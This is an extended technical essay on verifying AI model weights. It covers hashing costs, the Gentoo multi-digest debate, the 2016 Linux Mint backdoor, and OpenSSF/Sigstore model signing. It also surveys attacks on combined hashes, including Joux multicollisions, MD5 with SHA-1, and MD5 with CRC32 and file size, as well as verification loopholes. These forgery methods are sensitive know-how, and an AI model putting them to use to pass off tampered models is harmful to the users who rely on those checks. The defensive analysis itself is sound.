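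The table below uses Müller's result for SHA-512. The other speeds are round figures typical of recent desktop and server processors, and actual machines may differ by a factor of two. The last column assumes that the checkpoint is split into many pieces, that 16 cores share the work perfectly, and that the drive can supply data fast enough.

| Function | Speed on one core | 1 TB on one core | 1 TB on 16 cores |
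|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 0.7 GB/s | 24 minutes | 89 seconds |
| SHA-256 with processor support | 2 GB/s | 8 minutes | 31 seconds |
| SHA-512 | 0.61 GB/s | 27 minutes | 102 seconds |
| BLAKE3 | 4 GB/s | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

"Processor support" means the processor has special instructions for SHA-256, as many recent ones do. Without them, SHA-256 runs at around 0.5 gigabytes a second and takes over half an hour.

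The drive often affects the speed of a check more than the hash function does. A fast solid-state drive that delivers 7 gigabytes a second needs 143 seconds to read a terabyte, longer than any of the 16-core times. A hard disk at 250 megabytes a second needs 67 minutes, and even a single core computing MD5 would be idle for most of that time. On a smaller scale, Górny and colleagues needed about four minutes to check the whole Gentoo package tree when none of it was in memory, and most of that time was spent reading files.

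A program can compute a second digest without reading the file again. It loads a few megabytes at a time and feeds them to both functions, so only the processor time grows. On one core, the times of the two functions add up. SHA-256 and MD5 together take about 32 minutes on such a processor, four times as long as SHA-256 alone, because the obsolete MD5 is the slower of the two. If each function has its own core, the total is the time of the slower one, here 24 minutes.

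Software does not always compute both hashes in one read. Donenfeld found that Portage's code read each file from start to finish for one function, then reopened it and read it again for the other. With a small archive, the second read probably comes from memory. A one-terabyte checkpoint won't fit in most machines' memory, so the same code would read it from the drive twice, adding more than an hour on the hard disk.

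Górny also pointed out that the extra work falls mainly on honest users. They compute both digests every time, while an attacker searching for a matching file computes the second only when the first matches, which almost never happens.

### Tree hashing and sharding

Hashing a single file with ordinary SHA-256 cannot match the 16-core times. SHA-256 is an iterated function that has to process the blocks in order, so it can use only one core per file.

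Tree hashing removes this limit. Separate cores hash pieces of the file at the same time, and the program then combines their digests in a Merkle tree. BLAKE3 has this tree built in and uses 1,024-byte pieces. Its result doesn't depend on the number of cores. The tree also speeds up hashing on a single core, because one instruction can process data from several pieces at once.

People can build a tree from SHA-256 too, but they have to agree on the piece size, since a different size gives a different final digest. That digest also differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256, so standard tools can't check it. The scheme must also mark pieces of the file differently from lists of digests, or someone could pass off a list of digests as a file with the same final digest.

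This problem often doesn't arise with large models because their publishers split the weights into files called shards. If a one-terabyte checkpoint consists of 200 shards of 5 gigabytes, the manifest lists a SHA-256 digest for each shard, which one core can compute in about 2.5 seconds. Sixteen cores can hash 16 shards at once with ordinary tools. If a shard fails the check, the user has to download only those 5 gigabytes again.

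When data is split into shards or hashed as a tree, computing a second modern digest adds little or no waiting on a machine with spare cores. Saving time is therefore strongest as an argument for a single hash when the data is one huge file, the processor is slow or the software reads the file twice. In other cases, the better arguments are that a second hash adds complexity and brings little benefit.

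### Replacing a hash in old records

Those who want several digests reply that computing them is much easier than replacing a broken function across old records. Müller had twice helped to update Gentoo's manifests and called the job "a huge pain in the neck". Changing the function used in the top-level signature is easy because only one text must be signed again. To change the digests in all the manifests, someone must obtain every source archive. Some archives have licenses that forbid automatic downloading, so the developers must wait for someone who has a copy. The 2017 schedule provided for removing such packages if nobody could supply a BLAKE2b digest.

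Freeman said that if SHA-512 failed, Gentoo would install a repaired signing program, sign the top level again with a sound function, and rely on the BLAKE2b digests already in the manifests. Two digests wouldn't prevent the failure, but they would spare the developers from rehashing thousands of archives during a crisis. Donenfeld thought this concern was overblown because a broken SHA-512 would also undermine the web's encrypted connections, and he expected enough warning for a gradual change.

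Johnson, whose 2008 proposal began the cuts, later regretted one of their effects. In 2022 he described cases where a software project had published only SHA-1 or SHA-256 digests of a release, Gentoo had only SHA-512 and BLAKE2b, and the file had since disappeared. Without the file, nobody could prove that the two records referred to the same release. He had made a similar objection to dropping SHA-512 in 2021, noting that hardly any projects publish BLAKE2 digests.

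Computation is a small part of this problem for model weights. At 2 gigabytes a second, rehashing a petabyte, or a thousand one-terabyte checkpoints, takes about 139 hours on one core and less than nine on 16. An organization that holds all its files and controls all the records that refer to them can start with SHA-256 alone and rehash when it needs to. An organization that keeps digests of files it doesn't hold, such as models that other companies have withdrawn, can't rehash them later, so recording a second strong digest at the start is worth the processor time.

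## The case for signing the digest instead of adding more

An intruder who takes over a download server can replace ten digests as easily as one, so the number of digests matters little to supporters of signing. They want the publisher to sign the list with a secret key kept off the server. An intruder can then change the digests but can't produce a valid signature for the changed list.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, reports that people keep asking him what a signature adds when their connections are already encrypted and their tools keep a lockfile, which records the digest of each package a project uses. He concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds almost nothing visible. But a lockfile shows only that a package hasn't changed since the user recorded its digest. If the user first downloads the package after a break-in, the lockfile records the digest of the harmful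 version, and every later check will match.

### Linux Mint in 2016

On February 20, 2016, attackers changed download links on the website of Linux Mint, a popular version of Linux, to point to a copy with a backdoor. Linux Mint warned users on its blog the same day, and the project's leader, Clement Lefebvre, answered questions below the post. The attackers had come in through WordPress, which ran the site, and as far as he knew they had compromised only one edition. While he was replying, a reader noticed that the links still led to the attackers' server. Lefebvre concluded that this was a second attack and shut the website down. According to *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the industry foundation CNCF's catalogue of such attacks, hundreds of users downloaded the backdoored version, but the attackers did not obtain the developers' keys.

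Unsigned digests did help in this case. A reader in New Zealand downloaded the file through two links, supposedly from different mirrors, and found the same wrong MD5 digest both times, so he didn't install it. Lefebvre said the project learned of the attack quickly because people found contradictory MD5 digests, mostly because the digests were in many places. This is good evidence for keeping copies of a digest on separate servers, but it doesn't support using more hash functions, because a SHA-256 digest beside every MD5 digest would have been as easy to replace. Several readers asked for an encrypted website, which Lefebvre planned to provide, but he pointed out that it would have delivered the same false page.

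The blog post *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* concludes from this attack that publishers need signatures, but it exaggerates one danger by claiming that an attacker could easily have made a backdoored file with the same MD5 digest as the genuine one. That would require a second preimage, which nobody knows how to find in practice for MD5, and these attackers did not need one.

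Linux Mint was already signing its releases. Its mirrors carried a list of SHA-256 digests and a signature for the list, but the download page didn't mention them, so most users had no reason to look. One reader pointed out that an attacker who controls the website can also replace the link to the public key.

With signing, users therefore need a genuine key instead of a genuine digest. The key is easier to protect because it can stay the same for years, while digests change with every release. Linux Mint's key apparently dated from 2009. Anyone who had saved it before the attack could have used it to check a download of the affected edition, whatever the website showed that day.

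### How a signed manifest works

Publishers of AI models have a standard format for signing, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation, and the first stable version of the software came out in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the format was needed because nothing on model-sharing hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained.

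A model usually consists of several files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. A publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the weakness of that approach. Someone could combine files from different versions, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole model as a single block prevents this, but then a user who needs one file has to download and check everything. OMS instead puts one signature on a manifest of all the files, in these steps:

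1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder. It can also cut large files into shards, by default of one gigabyte, and hash them in parallel, so a one-terabyte file produces a thousand digests.
2. It lists the path of each file or shard with its digest, in a standard form.
3. It places the list in a statement that follows in-toto, a format for claims about software. It then signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope.
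4. It adds whatever a user will need to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one separate file, normally called model.sig. The model's own files don't change, so the method works with any model format.
5. The user's program checks the signature and who made it. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the signed list.

Red Hat demonstrates the last step with one of IBM's Granite models. It signs the model and then deletes the configuration file, and verification fails even though the weights are intact.

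The signing software supports SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, with SHA-256 as the default, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation. The signer chooses one algorithm for the whole manifest, and each file or shard gets exactly one digest. This limit comes more from the software than from the format, since in-toto's statement format labels each digest with its algorithm and can hold several digests of one file in the same field.

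Listing several digests while signing only one is common elsewhere. PyPI's *Model Signing*, the Python package index's download page for an early version of this software, lists SHA-256, MD5 and BLAKE2b digests for each file, but the signed statement on that page contains only the SHA-256 digest. An intruder who controlled the page could change the other two without affecting the signature.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

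A valid signature means little until the user knows whose signature to expect, since anyone can create a key and sign a harmful model with it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software's manual, therefore requires users to choose a verification method themselves, because no default would make sense. There are three main options:

| Method | What the signer must protect | What the user must know |
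|---|---|---|
| Own key pair | A long-lived private key | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A long-lived private key | A trusted root certificate and the signer's identity |
| Sigstore | A login account or automated job | The signer's identity and login provider |

A publisher that uses its own key pair depends on nobody else but has to deliver the public key to every user safely. A certificate reduces that work because an authority the user already trusts confirms that the key belongs to the publisher. With either method, the publisher can keep the private key in a hardware device that signs without revealing it.

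Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token that proves their identity. Sigstore's certificate authority exchanges the token for a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. An automated training job can get a certificate the same way, under its own identity. To check the model, the user specifies the identity and login provider they expect, and verification fails if either doesn't match the certificate.

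Sigstore also records each signature in a public log whose old entries no one can change or remove. The log is a Merkle tree, so a short list of digests is enough to prove that it contains a particular entry (about 28 digests for a log of 200 million entries). The signature file includes this proof and the time of the entry, which shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. Users can therefore still check the model against its signature years after the certificate has expired.

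The log's main benefit is that it exposes misuse. If a dishonest employee or a thief signs a model in a company's name, users' software will reject the signature unless it is in the log, where the company can find it. This works only if the company checks the log. Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity and is developing a tool to do so.

Split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models, are still possible with the log, although Google (2025) says it makes them impossible. A publisher could sign two versions of a model, log both and send each version to different people, and both would pass verification. The log would hold evidence of the deception, but somebody would have to compare the entries to find it.

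### Who signs models

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to sign its models routinely. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate needed to check these signatures from NGC's own server. An intruder who controlled that server and the model files could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users who had already saved the certificate would notice the change, as with Linux Mint's key, but new users would not.

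OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Model developers don't have to learn anything new, and a stranger can't pass off a model as Meta's. But if someone altered the weights between training and upload, the hub signs the altered version. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication.

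IBM released Granite 4.0 on October 2, 2025, and its article *granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that the company signs all of the family's checkpoints on Hugging Face. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, repeats IBM's claim that these are the first models with both a signature and certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had already been signing models for half a year, so Granite 4.0 could be first only in having both.

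IBM has since changed its signing method. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users check models up to Granite 4.2 against an IBM identity through Sigstore. They check models from Granite 5.0 on against a certificate chain from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. Because DigiCert has many other customers, IBM also publishes the fingerprints, or digests, of the exact certificates users should see. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that updates may break it.

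Hugging Face itself offers a more general feature, which lets developers sign commits, the recorded changes to a repository, with the encryption program GPG (*Signing commits with GPG*). Each developer has to set this up, and the signature covers a Git commit, which identifies its files by SHA-1. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by April 2026, and many of its repositories gave little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Signed models are probably still a small minority of those people download.

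### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature on a model covers only digests, as in Gentoo's manifests, so it is also valid for any other file with the same digests. Attackers have forged signatures using collisions in older hash functions, but this is very unlikely with SHA-256. Publishers have more reason to worry about their keys and training systems.

Someone who steals a publisher's key can sign any model, and users' software will accept it. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of what leaked keys can do, but in that attack the intruders inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds signed the result itself. Short-lived certificates would not have prevented this, because the legitimate system made the signature. Google acknowledges the same limit for models, saying that signing protects users as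 long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Publishers who use Sigstore have no long-lived key to steal, but a thief can still steal a login token, which should give only a few minutes of access. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled one type of key, Ed25519, that gave anyone who stole a single token permanent permission to sign. Publishers who use Sigstore have fewer secrets to guard, but they depend on more outside code and services.

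The verification program can fail too. In version 1.0 of the model-signing software, the command-line tool could detect a bad signature but still report that verification had passed and return the success code. An automated system that relied on that code would have accepted an altered model. This is the kind of failure Böck feared in the Gentoo debate. Sigstore's *Releases* lists the fix under version 1.0.1.

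The signature may also not cover every file. The software leaves out Git's own files by default, and the signer can exclude others. Version 1.1.0 added an option that lets users ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the signed manifest. With that option on, an attacker could add a code file to the folder without making verification fail. Whether the code runs depends on the software that loads the model.

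A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid. The coalition proposes that publishers add signed claims about training data or test results to the statement. Those claims can still be false, but users would know who is responsible for them.

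A signature also doesn't prove that a model is the version the user wanted. A dishonest hub can deliver an old release with known faults, and that release's signature will still pass. A digest that the user recorded for the right version would reveal the substitution. It would also protect the user if a thief later stole the publisher's key and signed a replacement. Nesbitt is right that a recorded digest can't show whether the first download was genuine, but after a careful first download it guards against some attacks that a signature doesn't stop.

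### A second digest inside the signed manifest

A second digest would help most if someone learned to find SHA-256 collisions. An outside contributor could then get a harmless tokenizer file into the signed manifest and later replace it on a mirror with a harmful one that has the same SHA-256 digest, much as a program's author could with Gentoo's archives. A BLAKE3 digest in the manifest would expose the swap if the software requires both digests to match.

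The second digest would also make the public log more useful. A dishonest publisher with two colliding models could sign one manifest, create one log entry and send different models to different users. No one could find a second entry, as they could if the publisher had signed two versions openly. If the manifest also listed BLAKE3 digests, it could match only one of the two models, unless they also collided under BLAKE3.

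But the signature algorithm first hashes the statement, usually with SHA-256. A publisher who can find collisions might prepare two statements with the same SHA-256 digest, each listing correct SHA-256 and BLAKE3 digests for a different model. One signature would be valid for both, and checking the extra digests would not expose the substitution. An outside contributor would find this much harder, because the publisher's software writes most of the statement. If attackers could also find second preimages, they could replace a statement that an honest publisher had already signed, which is the failure Donenfeld described for Gentoo. Protecting against either attack requires a second signature that hashes the statement with a different function.

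A second digest does not protect against a stolen signing key, a compromised training system or a developer who releases a harmful model, because whoever controls the signing process computes both digests for the harmful files and signs them.

The standard software can't yet put both digests in one manifest, but publishers who want the extra protection can sign the model twice, once with SHA-256 and once with BLAKE3, and publish both signature files. Users who check only the SHA-256 manifest get no benefit from the other. For a publisher whose models have no signature at all, signing once and telling users how to check it would do far more good. Linux Mint's unadvertised signatures showed why users need to be told.

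## How much strength a second hash function adds

A second hash function adds far less strength against collisions than the length of its digest suggests. Cordover had estimated the strength of a pair by multiplying the work of breaking MD5 by the work of breaking SHA-1. According to Joux, a standard cryptography handbook also suggested that a pair's strength might be close to such a product. In 2004, Joux showed that a pair is far weaker than that if even one function is an ordinary iterated function such as MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256.

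### Joux's attack, step by step

With an iterated hash function, an attacker can make a large set of different files that all share one digest (a multicollision) with little more work than making two colliding files. With an ideal n-bit function, the work of making such a set approaches 2^n as the set grows.

Suppose F and G are two iterated functions with 16-bit digests and 16-bit internal states. If the pair were as strong as a good 32-bit function, finding a collision would take about 2^16, or 65,536, evaluations. Joux's attacker gets there much sooner:

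1. Starting from F's standard initial state, find two different blocks, B1 and B1′, that lead to the same new state. A birthday search needs about 2^8 = 256 evaluations for this.
2. Starting from that new state, find two more blocks, B2 and B2′, that again lead to a common state. A file can now begin with B1 or B1′ and continue with B2 or B2′, so there are four files with the same F digest.
3. Continue until there are eight such pairs of blocks. Each pair doubles the number of files, which gives 2^8 = 256 files of equal length with the same F digest, after 8 × 256 = 2,048 evaluations.
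4. Compute G for all 256 files and look for two whose digests match.

All 256 files match under F, so any two that also match under G match under both. The files form 32,640 pairs, and each pair matches under G with probability 1/65,536, so the search succeeds about 39% of the time. It takes about 2,300 evaluations in total, less than 1/28 of 65,536. Adding a ninth pair of blocks doubles the number of files and raises the chance of success to about 86%.

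A series of t successive collisions in F produces 2^t files with the same F digest. If G has n-bit digests, the attacker needs about 2^(n/2) such files to find two that also collide in G, and therefore n/2 collisions in F. The total work is n/2 times the work of finding one F collision, plus 2^(n/2) evaluations of G. For two 256-bit functions with no known weakness, this comes to about 128 × 2^128, or 2^135, evaluations. Finding a collision in an ideal 512-bit function would take about 2^256. The second digest therefore doubles the length of the record but adds only about seven bits of collision strength.

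Cordover's own figures lead to a similar result. He puts a SHA-1 collision at 2^65 operations, so 64 of them take 2^71. Searching the resulting files for an MD5 match adds 2^64, and the total is still far below his figure of 2^115.

### Why an ideal second function doesn't prevent the attack

Joux's attack does not depend on any relation between the two hash functions. The attacker does not use G's internal structure and needs only enough files for a birthday search, which works on any function whose digests are as long as G's. Even if G were a random oracle, 2^(n/2) files would be enough. Cryptographers had long suspected that two similar functions might make a poor pair, but had assumed that two unrelated ones would be safe.

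An ideal G makes the last step take somewhat more computation. If G is iterated, the attacker can process the opening blocks that several files share just once. Otherwise the attacker has to process every file from the beginning, which multiplies the computation for the search by roughly the number of blocks.

The attacker must be able to find collisions in F's whole internal state, because each search starts from the state where the previous one ended. SHA-384 and the SHA-3 functions have states larger than their digests, so finding a collision in the state takes more work than finding one in the digest alone. Both functions in the pair need a large state to stop the attack. If one of them is SHA-256, the attacker can build the multicollision on it and leave the other function for the final search.

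Joux looked for published designs that his attack would break and found none. For example, the designers of RIPEMD had sketched a version with a double-length digest that runs two computations side by side. But these exchange part of their state after every round, so an attacker can't make one collide while ignoring the other. An ordinary list of digests has no such link between the functions.

The attack also needs files with enough blocks to hold all the collisions. Fischlin and Lehmann prove in *Security-Amplifying Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash Functions* that a pair of n-bit functions becomes much harder to break if every file has fewer than n/4 blocks. For SHA-256 and another 256-bit function with 64-byte blocks, the limit is just under 4 kilobytes. A program can cut a larger file into short pieces and apply both functions throughout a hash tree, which adds only a few percent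 to the computation. The proof assumes that attackers can obtain collisions with a fixed amount of work but can't exploit any other weakness, so it is weaker evidence for real functions than for ideal ones.

### Preimages and additional functions

A similar method finds a file that matches two given digests. In the 16-bit example, the attacker makes 16 pairs of blocks instead of eight, which gives 65,536 files that all reach the same F state. The attacker then tries final blocks until one leads from that state to the required F digest, which takes about 65,536 attempts. With this block added, every file has the right F digest, and on average one of them also has the right G digest. The total is about 135,000 evaluations, whereas a 32-bit function should require 4.3 billion.

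For two n-bit functions, a preimage therefore takes about 2^n work rather than 2^(2n), and the same attack gives a second preimage. Replacing an honest publisher's file is still infeasible, because matching both the MD5 and the SHA-1 digest of an existing file this way takes about 2^160 work, about the same as matching the SHA-1 digest alone.

Adding more functions helps only slightly. With three functions, the attacker treats the first two as a single function, uses the attack repeatedly to produce many files that collide under both, and searches them for two that also collide under the third. Joux estimates that this takes about n^(q−1) × 2^(n/2) operations for q iterated n-bit functions. Three 256-bit functions would take about 2^144, which is eight to nine bits more than two functions. Johnson was therefore right, to within a few bits, to argue from Joux's work that Gentoo's three digests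 were only as strong as the strongest of them.

### MD5 with SHA-1

Many older records list an MD5 and a SHA-1 digest for each file. An attacker who wants two files that match on both builds the multicollision on SHA-1, then searches it for an MD5 collision. This order is faster because a birthday search takes 2^64 evaluations for MD5's 128 bits but 2^80 for SHA-1's 160 bits. The known shortcuts for MD5 don't help directly in this search, because they require the attacker to choose the blocks freely, and the SHA-1 collisions have already fixed which blocks are available.

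Bhargavan and Leurent's *Transcript Collision Attacks* (2016) examined the combination of MD5 and SHA-1 because TLS versions up to 1.1 used it. At the time, the best estimate for an ordinary SHA-1 collision was 2^61 operations. The attack on the pair needs 64 such collisions, so the paper put its difficulty at 2^67. It gave 2^77 for a chosen-prefix collision, where the attacker decides how each of the two files begins.

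Four years later, Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, estimated about 2^67 for both kinds. Their chosen-prefix attack has three phases:

1. Take a harmless and a harmful beginning, and use one chosen-prefix collision to bring both to the same SHA-1 state.
2. Add 64 ordinary SHA-1 collisions after them. There are now 2^64 versions of the harmless file and 2^64 versions of the harmful one, all with the same SHA-1 digest.
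3. Compute about 2^64 MD5 digests to find a harmless and a harmful version that also match under MD5.

The attacker needs only one chosen-prefix collision, which is harder to find than an ordinary collision. In 2016 it took 2^77 hash computations and made up most of the attack's total work. By 2020 it took about 2^63, far less than the 64 ordinary collisions combined, so choosing how the files begin added little to the total.

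Leurent and Peyrin estimate that the attack would cost US$720,000, based on renting Nvidia GTX 1060 graphics processors at US$35 a month. One such processor would need about 1,700 years, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands. By the same estimate, an ordinary SHA-1 collision costs about US$11,000. Adding the MD5 digest therefore makes the attack about 65 times as expensive, which may deter a hobbyist but not a government or a large criminal group. Hardware has improved since 2020, so the price today is probably lower.

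As of December 2026, no one appears to have published two different files with the same MD5 and SHA-1 digests. This is weak evidence that using both hashes is safe, because producing such files would cost money and mostly demonstrate something cryptographers already expect to work. The files would also be easy to reuse. MD5 and SHA-1 both process 64-byte blocks, so anyone could add the same ending to both files and keep both digests equal.

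### MD5 with CRC32 and the file size

Some records list an MD5 digest, a CRC32 checksum and the file size. This combination is hardly stronger against forgery than MD5 alone, even though a forger has to match all three values.

Recording a file's size along with its MD5 hash adds no protection against the usual MD5 collisions, which replace some blocks with others of the same length. Recording a CRC32 as well makes the attack slightly harder. Stigge and colleagues set a file's CRC32 with a four-byte patch, but adding different bytes to the two files would destroy their MD5 collision. An attacker can get around this by making several MD5 collisions in succession.

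CRC32 is linear, so for two files of equal length, the difference between their checksums depends only on which bits differ. If the attacker swaps one colliding set of blocks for its partner, the checksum changes by a fixed 32-bit value, whatever the rest of the file contains. If the attacker makes several swaps, the total change is the XOR of the changes from each swap.

Suppose four swaps change a 3-bit checksum by 101, 011, 110 and 100. The first three changes cancel, because 101 XOR 011 XOR 110 = 000. Making only those three swaps therefore produces a different file with the original checksum. Any four 3-bit changes include some selection that cancels, because at most three 3-bit values can be independent.

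In the same way, 33 successive MD5 collisions always contain a selection of swaps whose CRC32 changes cancel. A program can find this selection in a tiny fraction of a second by solving 32 linear equations. Making those swaps produces a second file with the same size, CRC32 and MD5 digest as the first. Bhargavan and Leurent estimate that an ordinary MD5 collision takes about 2^16 evaluations, so 33 of them take about two million, or 2^21. At 128 bytes per collision, all the swaps fit into just over 4 kilobytes.

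Linearity makes the attack certain to work, but a 32-bit check without that structure would offer little more protection because its output is too short. The attacker could make 17 or 18 MD5 collisions and then use Joux's method, with a final search of roughly 2^16 or 2^17 evaluations.

The attacker can also choose how the two files begin. A chosen-prefix MD5 collision takes about 2^39 evaluations and usually leaves the files with different CRC32 checksums. The attacker then adds ordinary MD5 collisions until 32 of their CRC32 changes are independent. The right combination of swaps can then produce any 32-bit change, including the one that makes the two checksums equal.

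Even without a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker can use a few meaningless colliding blocks to make a harmless program and a harmful one with the same MD5 digest. *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday* demonstrates this with a tool called Stripwire. The tool appends the same encrypted commands to each of two blocks of data that share an MD5 digest, using the SHA-1 digest of one block as the key. Only the file that contains that block can decrypt the commands. The two files have different SHA-1 digests, so a list that included them would expose the swap, but an attacker who prepared the blocks as described above would also get past CRC32.

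### When both functions are weak

In Joux's attack, the attacker must use an ordinary birthday search to find a collision in at least one of the two hash functions. Joux left open whether an attacker with shortcuts for both functions could do much better. If so, a pair of broken functions might provide almost no protection.

Hoch and Shamir, in *On the Strength of the Concatenated Hash Combiner* (2008), found that a pair of hash functions can keep considerable strength even when both are weak. They assume that the attacker can run both compression functions backwards without any work. Given any two states of F, for example, the attacker immediately receives a random block that leads from one to the other. Collisions and preimages are then trivial to find for F or G alone, but a collision for both together still takes about 2^(n/2) work.

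The reason is that both functions process the same blocks. An attacker who chooses a block to steer F has no freedom left to steer G, and the block takes G to an unpredictable state. Hoch and Shamir prove the bound using F(M) ⊕ G(M), the XOR of the two digests. They show that this value looks like the output of a random n-bit function to anyone who makes far fewer than 2^(n/2) queries. Files that collide under both functions also have the same XOR, so finding them can't be easier than finding a collision in the XOR.

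The best theoretical argument for storing several digests when every function might fail is that finding a collision in two broken 160-bit functions at once could still take 2^80 operations. This bound applies only if the functions are independent and behave randomly apart from their assumed weaknesses. Nobody can prove that real functions meet these conditions, and MD5 seems not to.

Under these assumptions, one task remains difficult even against a single function. If two files leave the function in different states, the attacker must find one block that, when added to both files, brings it to the same state. This takes 2^64 work for an ideal 128-bit function. Mendel, Rechberger and Schläffer estimated in *MD5 Is Weaker Than Weak* (2009) that it takes only about 2^60 for MD5.

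Researchers searched for patterns in which a small difference between two MD5 states disappears when MD5 processes the same block in both files. The search took about 15,000 core-hours and found about 2^17 useful patterns. An attacker can then use any two states whose difference fits one of these patterns, and can find such a pair sooner than two equal states.

To attack MD5 together with SHA-1, the attacker first builds a SHA-1 multicollision, as Joux does, and then searches its files for two whose MD5 states differ in a way that adding the same block to both files will remove. The two files already have the same SHA-1 state, so they still share it after the block is added.

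Mendel and colleagues tested parts of the attack with working programs but didn't compute a complete collision. They consider their estimate of 2^60 conservative. The search for patterns took about as much work as 2^47 MD5 evaluations, a negligible part of that total, and they suggest that putting 128 times as much work into the search might reduce the total to 2^57.

The result hardly changes the work needed to attack MD5 and SHA-1 together today, because finding the SHA-1 collisions accounts for most of the 2^67 total. It would matter if finding a SHA-1 collision took about a hundredth of the work it does now. For now, it is mainly a reason not to treat 2^(n/2) as a guaranteed minimum for real functions.

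Preimages also become much easier to find when both functions are weak. In *The Sum Can Be Weaker Than Each Part* (2015), Leurent and Wang describe an attack that finds a file with two given digests in about 2^(n/2) work if the attacker can invert both compression functions, which matches Hoch and Shamir's bound. Two functions broken this badly would protect an honest publisher's files less well than one sound function does, but no known attack breaks MD5 or SHA-1 nearly this badly.

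### Second preimages for very long files

With Joux's attack, finding a second preimage for a pair of n-bit hash functions takes about 2^n work. Kelsey and Schneier had already reduced the work for a single iterated function to 2^n divided by the number of blocks, but for more than a decade nobody knew whether a similar reduction was possible for a pair.

The attack is difficult because the attacker must reach two states at once. Hashing the original file produces one F state and one G state after each block. A new beginning is useful only if it leads to the F state and the G state that follow the same block, and finding one by random attempts would take more than 2^n work.

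*New Attacks on the Concatenation and XOR Hash Combiners* (Dinur, 2016) describes a better attack. If a program feeds a hash function the same block repeatedly, the function moves along a path of states. Paths from many different starting points merge, so some states lie at the end of a great many paths. The attacker looks for a place in the original file where the F state and the G state are both easy to reach in this way, and then for a starting point from which both paths arrive after the same number of steps.

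The attack takes at least 2^(3n/4) work, and reaches that minimum only for a file of about 2^(3n/4) blocks. It takes less than 2^n work only if the file has at least 2^(2n/7) blocks. For two 160-bit functions such as SHA-1 and RIPEMD-160, the file must be at least 2^52 bytes, or about 4.5 petabytes, and at that size the work is still close to 2^160. For two 256-bit functions, the file would need about 2^73 blocks, but SHA-256 accepts at most 2^55.

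*Generic Attacks on Hash Combiners* (Bao, Dinur and colleagues, 2019) lists an improved attack that takes 2^(25n/34) work, slightly less than 2^(3n/4). This attack also needs extremely long files, and the paper names attacks on shorter files as an open problem. A one-terabyte file of model weights has only about 2^34 blocks. For files of this size, the second digest restores the few dozen bits of strength that a single iterated function loses on long files, though the 222 bits that a 256-bit function keeps were already more than enough.

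### Nesting

If two files have the same F digest, G(F(M)) is also the same for both, because G receives identical inputs. Any collision in the inner function is therefore a collision in the combined hash, however strong the outer function is. For example, the SHA-256 digest of a file's MD5 digest is 256 bits long, but finding two files that share it takes only about 2^16 MD5 evaluations, because any MD5 collision is enough.

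Signing a manifest with SHA-512 does not protect a file from an MD5 collision if the manifest identifies the file only by MD5.

Reversing the order, by taking the MD5 digest of a file's SHA-256 digest, is safer but still loses much of SHA-256's strength. The known MD5 shortcuts don't apply directly, because MD5 processes only a 32-byte value that the attacker can't freely choose. But the result has only 128 bits, so a birthday search finds a collision after about 2^64 attempts, compared with about 2^128 for SHA-256 alone.

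The same thing happens in universal hashing, where a program picks a function at random from a family and the designer can calculate how often two given inputs will collide. *Regular and almost universal hashing* (2016) reviews a result showing that when two such functions are nested, the upper limits on their collision probabilities add up. Nesting gives two files a second chance to collide, because files with different digests from the inner function can still collide in the outer one.

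Storing the inner digest as well avoids this problem. In F(M)‖G(F(M)‖M), the combination from Schneier's textbook, G processes the file itself, and both parts must match. Joux's attack still works as it does on a plain list of digests. G also receives F's digest, but this extra input is constant because every file in an F multicollision has the same F digest.

Other designs process the whole file twice. In Hash-Twice, the second pass starts from the state the first pass produced. The zipper hash does the same but processes the blocks in reverse order on the second pass. Both produce a single n-bit digest, so finding a collision takes at most about 2^(n/2) work. For very long files, Bao and colleagues list second-preimage attacks of about 2^(13n/22) on Hash-Twice and 2^(3n/5) on the zipper hash. Both designs also require a program to read a large file twice, whereas it can compute two separate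 digests in one read.

### XOR

The XOR of two digests can be weaker than either digest alone. If the two hash functions are identical or closely related, the XOR can be the same for every file. Publishers can avoid this by choosing unrelated functions, but Leurent and Wang showed that XOR loses preimage strength even then.

When two iterated functions, F and G, process the same file, a change to the file usually changes the states of both, which makes the states hard to control independently. Leurent and Wang get around this with a structure built from multicollisions. It contains 2^t states for F and 2^t states for G, and the attacker can assemble a file that reaches any pair of one F state and one G state.

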